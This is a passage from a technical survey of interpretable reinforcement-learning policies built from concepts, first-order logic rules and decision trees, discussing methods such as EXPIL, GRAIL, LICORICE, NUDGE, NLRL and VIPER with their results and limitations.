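If the chosen concepts have the same values in both states, the agent has to treat the two states alike. The algorithm therefore looks for concepts that fail to distinguish two states only when their D is small. If ε is the largest D among the pairs that remain indistinguishable, computed with the Q of the optimal policy, then the best policy based on those concepts falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 this bound is 20,000ε, which is too loose to be very informative about a real agent.

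The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. Raman and colleagues used it to choose a quarter of the concepts in each bank and compared it with random choice and two simple heuristics. With perfect concept values, it beat the best of these by 159% in Cart-Pole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with keys and doors, and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong, although it was among the best there when a neural network predicted the concepts from images. Choosing concepts well also cannot make up for choosing too few, since no Cart-Pole agent with two concepts scored above 38 on a scale from 0 to 100.

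### Inventing predicates

*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) uses what logicians call predicate invention. Its agent builds its own predicates from two general measurements, the distance between two objects and the direction from one to the other, rather than relying on a bank of task-specific concepts.

A trained neural agent or a person first plays the game, and the method collects 800 examples for each action. It then cuts each measurement into narrow ranges, each of which gives a candidate predicate, such as "the enemy is between 0.04 and 0.05 from the player". Two scores decide which candidates are useful for an action such as jumping:

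necessity = average truth of the predicate in states where the player jumped

sufficiency = average falsehood of the predicate in states where the player did something else

A predicate that covers every possible distance to the enemy has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, because it is true in every state. A predicate that covers a very narrow range usually has low necessity instead. In Getout, a game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, fewer than 2% of the narrow predicates had a necessity above 0.1.

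EXPIL searches for rules that combine the best candidates. It also joins neighbouring ranges with "or", then drops the least helpful ranges until sufficiency is high enough. One invented predicate for Getout is true when the enemy is 0.04 to 0.08 away from the player, which looks like a safe distance for a jump. Finally, the agent learns a weight for each rule by itself playing the game.

| Game | Random play | Human | PPO network | NUDGE | EXPIL | Rules in EXPIL |
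|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 27 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 101 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 59 |

NUDGE is a logic-based agent that normally relies on predicates written by people. Sha and colleagues withheld these predicates, so NUDGE's scores mainly reflect how much it depends on them. The comparison with PPO is more informative: EXPIL outscores PPO in two games and nearly ties it in the third.

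The invented predicates have no names, and some are hard to interpret. For example, one jump rule requires the direction between door and player to be between 184 and 188. The policy for Loot has 101 rules, so a person could follow a single decision but would struggle to read the whole policy. Since the scores measure how well a predicate coincides with the demonstrated actions, EXPIL could easily pick up a cue that merely accompanies the real reason for those actions.

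### Learning what "left of" means

GRAIL starts with words for relations, such as "left of", and learns their meanings. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out that the same word needs different definitions in different games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. A skier approaching a flag has to know which side of it they are on before they reach it.

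Each spatial predicate in GRAIL is a small neural network. Its inputs are the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and its output is a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Training on reward alone might produce a useful function with the wrong name, since nothing would stop "left" and "right" from trading places. A large language model therefore writes a generic version of each predicate as a short Python function, and the training loss includes a penalty for departing from it:

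loss = policy loss + (1 − κ·t/T) · c · disagreement

Disagreement is the average cross-entropy between the learned and generic functions over a 49 by 49 grid of offsets. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, t/T is the fraction of training completed, and κ sets how far the penalty fades by the end.

Training has two stages, because an agent can't tell which rules are useful before it knows what their words mean. In the first, the agent uses only logic rules in a simplified game without enemies and learns the predicates. In the second, the predicates stay fixed while a neural policy, and a module that mixes it with the rules, learn to play the full game. This design comes from BlendRL, an earlier agent whose predicates people defined by hand. The first stage gave these average returns:

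| Source of the predicates' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's functions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's functions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| No predicates (deep agent) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model nor the reward was enough alone. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as GRAIL, so the penalty there mainly helps keep the predicates' meanings consistent with their names. The learned functions also changed in sensible ways. In Skiing, "left of flag" came to cover positions uphill of the flag as well as to its left. In Kangaroo, Shindo and colleagues found that agents reached more goals as their predicates diverged from the language model's versions.

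Results in the full games were mixed. GRAIL with Claude had the highest return in Kangaroo (8,155) but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with expert definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return but never rescued all the divers, whereas GRAIL with GPT-4o did so about once per episode.

Some of the learned meanings were wrong. "Left of ladder" was sometimes true for a player beside a different ladder on another platform, so a rule containing those words would mislead anyone who read them literally. Such errors are easy to find because each predicate has only two inputs, so a single heat map shows the whole function. People or language models still have to supply the list of predicates and the rules, and GRAIL takes its objects from OCAtari.

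### Concepts from a few labelled frames

Another approach skips the object list and trains a network to predict named concepts directly from images. This requires labels, and earlier methods assumed labels were available for every state the agent visited in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 2,000 or more.

The method alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. The current policy plays, and the method keeps a random sample of the frames, because successive frames are nearly identical. Several concept networks then predict the concepts in each sampled frame, and the annotator labels the frames on which they disagree most. The concept network g trains on the new labels and is then frozen while f learns to choose actions with PPO. The cycle then repeats, because a better policy reaches states that a weaker one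 does not.

| Environment | Labels for LICORICE | Labels for the unlimited method | Share of top reward with GPT-4o as annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole from images | 500 | 4 million | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | under 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | under 25% |

LICORICE achieved nearly the full reward in all five games when given perfect labels, which came from the games' code or memory instead of real annotators. Each part of the method mattered in at least one game. For example, the Cart-Pole agent got only 53% of the top reward when all the labelling was done in one round.

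GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, labelled concepts fairly well in the two simple grid worlds. It did badly where concepts were exact coordinates or depended on several frames, and 82% of its labels in Boxing were wrong. Newer models may well do better.

*CDE* (2025) uses segmentation masks as concepts and treats the vision-language model's output as noisy supervision during training, rather than relying on such labels directly. This should make the agent more robust to labelling errors, but its masks, like those described earlier, show only where things are.

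In LICORICE, f is a neural network. Ye and colleagues show that correcting the concept "door open" can change the agent's action, so people can test what the policy responds to. But nobody can read how f weighs its concepts, so the policy isn't intrinsically interpretable the way a SCoBot's tree is.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a door is open, and gives 0.91 when a key is nearby and 0.97 when it isn't. A person reads "open" both times, while f can use the difference to locate the key. Researchers call this leakage. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, a concept leaks information about the task when

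I(predicted concept; correct answer) > I(true concept; correct answer)

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes one score for this kind of leakage and a second for information that one concept carries about another. Margeloiu's tests on image classifiers had already found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

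Some designs deliberately give the policy information beyond the concepts. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares "hard" policies, which receive only the concepts, with "soft" ones, which also receive unnamed information through a residual layer. It conjectures that the concepts become less informative about the policy as this layer grows. GRAIL's second stage lets through more information, because its neural policy receives the raw pixels.

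Other designs close these routes to varying degrees. Hard concept bottleneck models, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes them, round each concept to 0 or 1 before making a prediction, which would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. LICORICE trains its concepts only on labels, so the reward cannot train them to encode other information, though continuous values may still carry some. SCoBots go furthest, because a value such as a distance of 22 pixels comes from a fixed subtraction and cannot carry hidden information. Even their optional residual link passes only named object properties to the action selector.

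*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that strict models lose too much accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a strict model was right 48% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73% of the time and predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded properly to interventions, as long as training penalised it for wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. For a typical species, the two models shared about four of their five most heavily weighted inputs.

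This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its concepts sensibly, but it is a weaker defence of leaky policies that people are supposed to read. The additional 25 points of accuracy must come from information beyond the 22 concepts, so a reader who sees only those concepts cannot work out the answers that depend on it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But if f is readable and the concepts don't leak, a person can reconstruct every decision the model makes, including the bad ones.

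Delfosse and colleagues leave out unnamed residual information for readability and let users add functions to F when something is missing. This works if a person can name the missing quantity and write a formula for it. A distance takes one line of code, but their functions cannot represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and the researchers suggest that such games may need a path-finding algorithm in the concept layer.

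## Policies written as first-order logic rules

The Pong rules in the first section named particular objects, the ball and the agent's paddle. First-order logic adds variables, which can stand for any object, so a single rule can deal with one enemy or with five. In Getout, the key-and-door game from the previous section, a rule for moving right might be

right(agent) ← type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)

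A predicate with its arguments, such as on_right(O2, O1), is an atom. O1 and O2 are variables, while a constant such as obj2 names a specific object. An atom without variables, such as on_right(obj2, obj1), is a fact. The atom before the arrow is the head of the rule, and the conditions after it are the body. The head follows whenever some choice of objects for the variables makes every condition true. Under this rule, the agent moves right if it has no key and the key is to its right.

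Forward reasoning derives actions from the facts of the current state. It substitutes objects for a rule's variables in every possible way and adds the rule's head as a new fact whenever the whole body holds. Getout's four objects (agent, key, enemy and door) allow 12 ways to fill O1 and O2 with different objects. If obj1 is the agent and obj2 is a key to its right, only one of the 12 satisfies all the conditions, and it yields the fact right(agent). The procedure can then run again, so that one rule's conclusion serves as another rule's condition.

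### Learning rules in a world of blocks

Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens brought first-order logic into reinforcement learning in 2001 and called the approach relational reinforcement learning. Their agents learned rules for simple block-stacking tasks without knowing in advance how actions change the world. Jiang and Luo note in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this line of work scaled poorly and relied on operations that gradient descent cannot train.

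Jiang and Luo's own method, NLRL, makes the choice of rules continuous. It builds on ∂ILP, a differentiable form of inductive logic programming, which looks for rules that imply a set of positive examples and none of the negative ones. Every fact gets a value between 0 and 1. The method generates all candidate rules of a certain form in advance and gives each a trainable weight, and the weights of the candidates for one rule sum to 1. A reasoning step applies all candidates at once and merges their conclusions with a soft version of "or":

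a ⊕ b = a + b − ab

For example, two conclusions that each have a truth value of 0.5 combine to 0.75. Because every operation is differentiable, ordinary policy-gradient training can raise the weights of rules that lead to reward.

In the STACK task, four blocks lie on the floor and the agent has to pile them into one column. It knows which thing is on which, which blocks are on top, and which object is the floor. NLRL learned these rules, shown with their weights:

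0.964: pred1(X, Y) ← on(X, Z), top(Y)

0.970: pred2(X) ← on(X, Y), isFloor(Y)

0.923: pred4(X, Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y, X)

0.960: pred3(X) ← on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X)

0.903: move(X, Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y)

The agent invented the predicates pred1 to pred4, so a reader has to work out what they mean. The predicate pred3 is true of the top block in a column of at least two, and pred4 is true of a block that stands alone on the floor. Under the last rule, the agent therefore moves single blocks onto an existing column.

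Jiang and Luo point out that no rule applies when all the blocks are on the floor, so the agent has to move at random. Every training episode starts in this state. Of the 25 possible moves, 12 put one block on another, so the agent should waste about one move on average before it stacks a block. Each move reduces the return by 0.02, which would explain most of the gap between the agent's return of 0.910 and the best possible 0.940.

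The weights are close to 1 partly because of how NLRL picks actions. If the values of all actions add up to less than 1, NLRL spreads the missing probability evenly over the actions, so the agent can act reliably only if its rules have weights near 1. With ordinary normalisation, only the relative values would matter, and Jiang and Luo found that this led to "tricky policies".

"Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning" compares NLRL with a small neural network on the block tasks and on a task where the agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. In the windy version, the agent has a 10% chance of moving downwards whatever action it chooses.

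| Task | Situation | NLRL | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | Training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK | Top two blocks swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK | Seven blocks instead of four | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Windy cliff | Training | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff | Start at top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Windy cliff | 7 by 7 grid instead of 5 by 5 | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

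The UNSTACK results probably overstate the rules' advantage, because the network trained from a single starting arrangement and seems to have memorised one route. When wind pushed the agent into more varied states during training, the network beat NLRL from all three new starting points, but it still failed on larger grids. The more robust advantage of the rules is therefore that they carry over to problems of a different size.

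NLRL's main weakness is the number of candidate rules. A template fixes a rule's form, such as how many variables it may have, and NLRL has to store and weigh every rule that fits. With 20 atoms to choose from, there are 190 possible bodies of two atoms and 4,845 of four. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) attach weights to predicates instead of whole rules in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, and report much better scaling. NUDGE still weights whole rules but generates far fewer of them.

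### How NUDGE gets from facts to an action

Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, whose policy is a chain of three functions:

π(s) = act(reason(perceive(s)))

The perception step turns the object list into facts with values between 0 and 1. For example, a small differentiable function converts the distance between obj1 and obj3 into the probability that they are close, which becomes the value of closeby(obj1, obj3).

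The reasoning step then applies the rules. The truth of a rule's body is the product of the values of its conditions. When several choices of objects could satisfy the same body, NUDGE combines their results with a smooth maximum:

smax(x₁, …, xₙ) = τ log(exp(x₁/τ) + … + exp(xₙ/τ))

For a small τ, this is very close to the largest of the values, but it is differentiable.

The policy has a fixed number of slots for rules, and each slot has its own set of weights over all the candidates, which sum to 1. In Getout there were 5 slots and 10 candidates. The value of a conclusion is the smooth maximum, over the slots, of

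Σ (weight of rule in this slot) · (truth of rule's body)

An agent may take the same game action for different reasons, so NUDGE gives each reason its own action atom, such as right-to-key and right-to-door. Finally, it scores each action by taking the smooth maximum over that action's atoms, and applies a softmax to turn these scores into probabilities.

Delfosse and colleagues print the five rules that NUDGE learned for Getout. Suppose the agent does not yet have the key, the key and the door are both to its right, and an enemy is some distance away. The table below uses their rule weights with fact values made up for illustration. The object types are certain, closeby(agent, enemy) is 0.30, and the other facts are nearly certain.

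| Rule | Truth of the conditions | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump if an enemy is close | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.171 |
| Right if no key and key to the right | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.941 | 0.29 | 0.273 |
| Right if key in hand and door to the right | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.006 |
| Left if no key and key to the left | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.050 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| Left if key in hand and door to the left | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000 | 0.30 | 0.000 |

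With τ = 0.01, the smooth maximum gives right a score of 0.273 and left a score of 0.018. Jump has 0.171, and idle, which has no rule, has 0. A plain softmax turns these into

right 29%, jump 26%, left 23%, idle 22%

This agent would act almost at random, because with four actions and scores between 0 and 1, a plain softmax can never give any action more than 48%. In one of the paper's examples, however, the agent moves right with 95% probability, so the actual system presumably scales up the scores first, although the paper does not mention this step. Dividing the scores by 0.05, for instance, would give probabilities of 88% for right, 11% for jump, and less than 1% each for left and idle.

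The weights also set priorities between rules. In this state, jumping outranks moving right once closeby(agent, enemy) rises above about 0.48. Once the agent has the key, the rule for going to the door applies instead, with a weight of 0.56 rather than 0.29, and jumping outranks it only if closeby is above about 0.96. If the printed weights are a good guide, the agent lets enemies get much nearer on its way to the door than on its way to the key, though a reader has to calculate these thresholds from the policy to see this.

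Because every step in NUDGE is differentiable, its gradients can also be used to measure how strongly each fact influences an action. In one Getout state where the agent moved right, the facts with large gradients included that the agent did not have the key and that the key was to its right. When Delfosse and colleagues applied the same method to a neural agent in that state, the input that ranked second was the key's horizontal velocity, which makes little sense as a reason for the move.

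### Finding the rules and setting their weights

NUDGE gets its candidate rules by searching, with a trained neural agent as a guide. The search for a jump rule might start from

jump(agent) ← type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy)

It extends this rule by one condition at a time, such as closeby(O1, O2) or on_left(O2, O1), and scores each extended rule R on states that the neural agent visited:

score(R) = (1/N) Σ π_network(s) · π_R(s)

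Here π_R is a policy with R as its only rule. The dot multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and adds up the products, which gives the chance that both would pick the same action. N measures how often the rule's body is true across these states, so that a vague rule doesn't score well just because it nearly always applies. The search keeps the k best rules, extends those again, and returns all the rules it kept along the way.

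This works only for actions that the neural agent uses. If it never jumps, all jump rules get the same score, so the search for them is random. People still have to provide the predicates, the starting rules, and limits on how often a predicate may appear in a rule.

The weights start at random, and NUDGE learns them by playing. A neural network called the critic estimates the value v(s) of each state, meaning the return to expect from it. After each action, NUDGE computes how much better things went than the critic expected, and adjusts the rule weights W accordingly:

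δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

W ← W + α δ ∇ log π(a | s)

A positive δ makes the action more likely in similar states by raising the weights of the rules that favour it. The critic also learns from δ. After training, NUDGE can discard rules with low weights. The rules alone then choose actions, without the critic or the guiding network, so NUDGE is intrinsically interpretable.

### NUDGE's results in three logic games

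Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on Getout and two other small games. In 3Fishes, which Sha and colleagues call Threefish, the agent is a fish that must eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In Loot, the agent must collect keys and open chests of the same colour. The neural PPO agents also received object lists, so this comparison is fairer than those with pixel-based agents described earlier.

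NUDGE outscored PPO in 3Fishes and varied less between runs in Getout. In Loot it learned faster, and PPO needed 5 million training steps there instead of 800,000. A version that accepted every generated rule, without guidance from a network, did worse than both NUDGE and PPO in all three games. It had 30 rules for 3Fishes and 40 for Loot, compared with 6 and 8 in the smallest guided version.

Another test took NUDGE's rules and fixed all the weights at 1, to imitate a classic logic agent:

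| Game | Random play | All weights 1 | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 11.59 | 17.86 |
| 3Fishes | −0.73 | −0.24 | 0.05 |
| Loot | 0.57 | 0.51 | 5.66 |

Learned weights clearly matter in Loot, where the unweighted rules did no better than random play. In 3Fishes, the difference between weighted and unweighted rules is about as large as the spread between runs. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that differentiable reasoning is superior to reasoning without weights. But equal weights also remove priority among the rules, so when one rule favors jumping and another favors moving right, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A classic logic program would usually order its rules, and NUDGE has not been compared with a program that does.

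The trained agents then played changed versions of the games without further training. In the changed 3Fishes, colour instead of size decides which fish are safe to eat. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the predicate is_bigger with same_color in NUDGE's rules, and the agent scored 3.6, compared with −0.4 for PPO. This is good evidence that people can edit such a policy. It does not show that NUDGE generalises better, because nobody could make a similar edit to PPO's network.

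The other two variants are a better test of generalisation, because NUDGE played them with its rules unchanged. Its score in Loot stayed at 5.6 when the chests had different colours, while PPO scored 0.8. In a larger Getout level with five enemies, NUDGE's score fell from 17.86 to 3.6, but PPO scored −20.9, hardly better than random play.

### A misleading comparison on Atari

The same paper reports that NUDGE, using rules supplied by an expert instead of finding its own, did better than DQN in the Atari game Asterix and about as well in Freeway. DQN's Asterix score of 124.5 is odd because it is lower than the 235 listed for random play in the same table.

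The DQN figures come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), which reports two kinds of test. In one, agents take over from 100 positions in a human expert's games, and only points scored after that count. DQN scored 124.5 in this test, below the 164.5 scored by random play. In the other, agents play from the start of the game after a short random wait. The table below adds Double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate returns.

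| Agent | Asterix | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, from human positions | 124.5 | 25.8 |
| DQN, from the start of the game | 6,012 | 30.3 |
| Double DQN, from the start of the game | 15,150 | 31.8 |
| NUDGE with expert rules | 6,259 | 21.4 |

With the more suitable figures, NUDGE scores about the same as DQN and far below Double DQN in Asterix, and below both in Freeway. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN was highly unstable in Asterix, which makes it a poor baseline for that game. The Atari scores do show that an agent using a few expert rules can play Asterix reasonably well, given a good object list.

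### Rules that share control with a network

Logic rules are easier to scale up if they make only some of the decisions. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restrict their method, NSRL, to rules that form a chain of relations:

action(x, y) ← R₁(x, z₁), R₂(z₁, z₂), …, Rₙ(zₙ₋₁, y)

A matrix of zeros and ones can represent a relation, with a 1 for each pair of objects the relation links. Multiplying two such matrices combines their relations. If the first links the agent to a ladder and the second links the ladder to a key, the product has a positive entry for the agent and the key. An attention network assigns a weight to each relation at each step, so the method does not have to list all possible rules.

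The result then passes through another small neural network, which estimates the value of each action. Ma and colleagues classify NSRL as intrinsically interpretable, but the rules they extract show only which chains of relations had the most weight, not how the final network used them.

HRL-ID, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present in *Deduction with Induction*, extracts rules in much the same way but also uses them to choose actions while training continues. It splits control between two levels. The upper level picks a destination, and a network trained with Double DQN makes the individual moves. One rule for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders and locked doors, is

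Move(agent, key) ← WithoutObject(agent, key)

In each state, the agent follows the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, a high-level network usually picks the destination, and the rest of the time the choice is random. The agent extracts a new set of rules whenever its success rate at a subgoal changes by more than a fixed amount.

HRL-ID learned faster than NSRL and a hierarchical version of DQN in Montezuma's Revenge and Kangaroo, and had an early lead in Adventure. Each task covered only part of a game, such as fetching one key. Zhang and colleagues also moved rules between games by replacing "key" with the general idea of a collectable item and then with "apple", which helped somewhat in Kangaroo. They had to choose by hand which idea to generalise.

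HRL-ID's rules help select the agent's actions, so they do more than describe a network. A reader can use them to see why the agent is heading for the key, but not why it jumped off the ladder on the way. When no rule applies, the reader can't see why the agent chose its destination either.

In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a neural critic, as NUDGE does, but make the policy a rule ensemble, a set of weighted if-then rules in which each rule that applies adds its weight to a total. The critic is used only in training, so the rules alone choose the actions and the whole policy is readable. Yang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat representative neural and symbolic methods in seven environments. An earlier version from 2025, *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*,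 had similar results against DQN, PPO and the actor-critic method A2C.

### Logic programs extracted from trained agents

Rules can also come from an agent that has finished training. Two papers from July 2026 do this for opposite purposes.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, use logic rules to describe a neural network, which still chooses the actions. They record the agent's action in each state, translate the states into human-defined predicates, and use a program called ILASP to find the shortest set of rules that reproduces those actions. One agent, a DQN, drives a car through an intersection. According to its extracted rules, it sets its speed mainly by its distance from other crossing vehicles and speeds up only if none is in the way.

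They also propose measures of how well the rules fit. The activation rate of a rule is

(times the agent took the action and the rule implied it) / (times the agent took the action)

Tracking the activation rate during training can show which actions have settled into a stable pattern, even if the agent's return no longer changes. But the rate does not count the times when the rule implied an action and the agent took a different one, so a rule that always recommended braking would have a perfect activation rate for braking.

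*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) aims to replace a trained PPO agent's network with a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program is an ordered list of rules built to imitate the agent, and it acts by following the first rule that applies. The method then edits the program, for example by adding, deleting or reordering rules, and keeps an edit only if it increases the return. Garrido-Merchán calls the extraction post hoc, but the finished program chooses the actions, so it counts here as an intrinsically interpretable policy.

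How much can such a program lose by disagreeing with its teacher? If ε is the share of time that the teacher spends in states where the two disagree, with earlier steps counting for more, and R is the largest possible reward, then

loss ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Like the similar bound for selected concepts, this one is very loose. With γ = 0.99, even a disagreement rate of one in a thousand allows a loss of 20R. The exact loss depends on what each disagreement costs:

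loss = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s) · A(s)

The sum covers the states where the program and the teacher disagree. Here d(s) is the share of time that the teacher spends in state s, and A(s) is how much more return the program would get by taking the teacher's action there once and then continuing as usual. A(s) is negative where the program's choice is better. Garrido-Merchán could compute all these quantities in a task with a key, a door and 16,944 states. A guarantee based on them was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

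The edited program had the best possible return in all 15 runs. When the teacher's training was cut short, the program outperformed the teacher it was extracted from in every run. This method of checking edits requires exact knowledge of how the environment works. In larger tasks, the method would have to estimate returns from sample games.

In a second key-and-door task, the agent learned on an 8 by 8 grid. A nine-rule program then had returns of 0.947 on a 6 by 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 by 16 grid, while decision trees using absolute coordinates scored zero on both. Much of this success comes from a predicate called nav, which searches the grid for the shortest path to an object and gives the next move. The rule "take the action that nav gives for the goal" is readable and works on any grid because someone has already programmed the navigation. Garrido-Merchán attributes the transfer to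 the relational representation, not to the choice of a logic program over a tree.

The method did worse where there were no relations to use. In Cart-Pole, where the rules can only compare single numbers with thresholds, they performed worse than decision trees in all 15 runs. Garrido-Merchán proves that when the right action depends on a weighted sum of d features, the number of such rules can grow as B^(d−1), where B is the number of intervals per feature. With four features and ten intervals each, that is on the order of 1,000 rules.

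*Neural DNF-MT* (2025) trains a differentiable logic model with actor-critic methods and then extracts rules that closely approximate it. The rules are the policy only if they are then used in place of the trained model, rather than just to describe it.

### What the predicates leave out

A logic policy treats two states alike if its predicates do not distinguish them. NUDGE's predicates for Getout cover the types of objects, whether two objects are close, which of them is further left, and whether the agent has the key. None of them describes movement, so no rule can distinguish an approaching enemy from one walking away, however long the policy trains. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE needs a sufficiently expressive set of predicates. Methods that learn predicates, such as EXPIL and GRAIL, relax this limit, and *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gets around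 it by adding a neural policy.

Weighted rules can also be hard to read together, even when each is clear by itself. Two of the rules that NUDGE learned for 3Fishes, with labels that Delfosse and colleagues added, are

0.445: down_to_dodge ← the other fish is bigger and to the left

0.601: up_to_eat ← the other fish is bigger and to the left

The two rules have identical conditions, so they always apply together, and the upward one always gets the higher score. Its label is also wrong, because the agent cannot eat a bigger fish. If its arguments are in the same order as in the other games, a third rule, right_to_eat, moves the agent right when a smaller fish is to its left. Rules like these may help explain why NUDGE scored far below Sha and colleagues' human players in this game.

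Only a careful reader would notice such errors, but a neural network would have no rules to check. How hard the errors are to find depends on how the rules combine. In NUDGE, the strongest rule for each action largely determines that action's score. In a rule ensemble, several weak rules can outweigh a strong one, so a reader has to add up all the rules that apply. An ordered list needs no arithmetic, but the tenth rule matters only when the first nine do not apply, so the reader has to keep all nine in mind.

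## Policies written as decision trees

A decision tree lets a reader understand an action by following a single path from the first test (the root) to the action (a leaf), which an ordered rule list does not allow. In the standard kind, an axis-aligned tree, each test compares one number with a threshold, as in "pole angle ≤ 0.02".

Such tests are easy to read but hard to learn by reinforcement learning. Methods such as PPO rely on gradients, so a small change in a weight must cause a small change in the output. Suppose the pole's angle is 0.03. Moving the threshold from 0.010 to 0.011 changes nothing for this state, while moving it past 0.03 sends the state down another branch. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the choice of which number to test cannot change gradually. Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that most people still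 build trees with greedy algorithms such as CART. CART picks the test that best separates the labels at the root, then does the same within each branch. But it needs a fixed set of labelled examples, which an agent learning by trial and error does not have.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that a change near the root also disrupts everything below it. If training replaces a root test on the pole's angle with one on the cart's position, every lower test receives a different mix of states from the one it was chosen for. The new policy also visits different states, which changes the data for the next update.

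Researchers avoid these problems by training a tree to imitate a trained network, by finding a substitute for the missing gradient, or by using an exact model of the environment to search for the best tree.

### Copying a trained network

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. A trained network, the teacher, plays many episodes, and CART fits a tree to the recorded states and actions. Once a mistake takes the tree to a state the teacher never visited, the tree is likely to make more mistakes. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, note that these errors compound quadratically with the length of the task.

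In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the tree plays instead of the teacher. For each state the tree visits, the teacher records the action it would have taken, and CART fits a new tree to all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to recover from the tree's own mistakes.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives each state a weight:

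weight(s) = V\*(s) − min Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and the teacher acts from then on. V\*(s) is the return if the teacher chooses that action too. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake in s. The table shows two states in Pong, with returns made up for illustration:

| State | Q\* of up | Q\* of stay | Q\* of down | Weight |
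|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball has just left the agent's paddle | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 − 0.89 = 0.02 |
| Ball is about to pass below the paddle | −0.80 | −0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 − (−0.80) = 1.70 |

Suppose a small tree has room for one more test, which could correct either 40 harmless states or a single state where the ball is about to get past. DAgger would correct the 40, but VIPER would correct the single state, because the 40 harmless states have a weight of 0.02 each and total only 0.80, less than the weight of the single state.

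The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The latest tree plays some episodes. In the first round, the teacher plays.
2. The teacher labels the visited states, and these examples join the dataset.
3. VIPER draws a sample from the whole dataset, in which an example's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. CART fits a new tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Some teachers, such as those trained with PPO, output action probabilities instead of expected returns. For these teachers, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as Q\*.

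Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an exact formula for what the tree loses over an episode:

teacher's return − tree's return = expected sum of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, tree's action)]

The sum covers the states that the tree visits. VIPER's weight is an upper bound on each term, so it can be larger than the term itself. If one action is disastrous and two others are equally good, the state gets a high weight even though confusing the two good actions doesn't lower the return.

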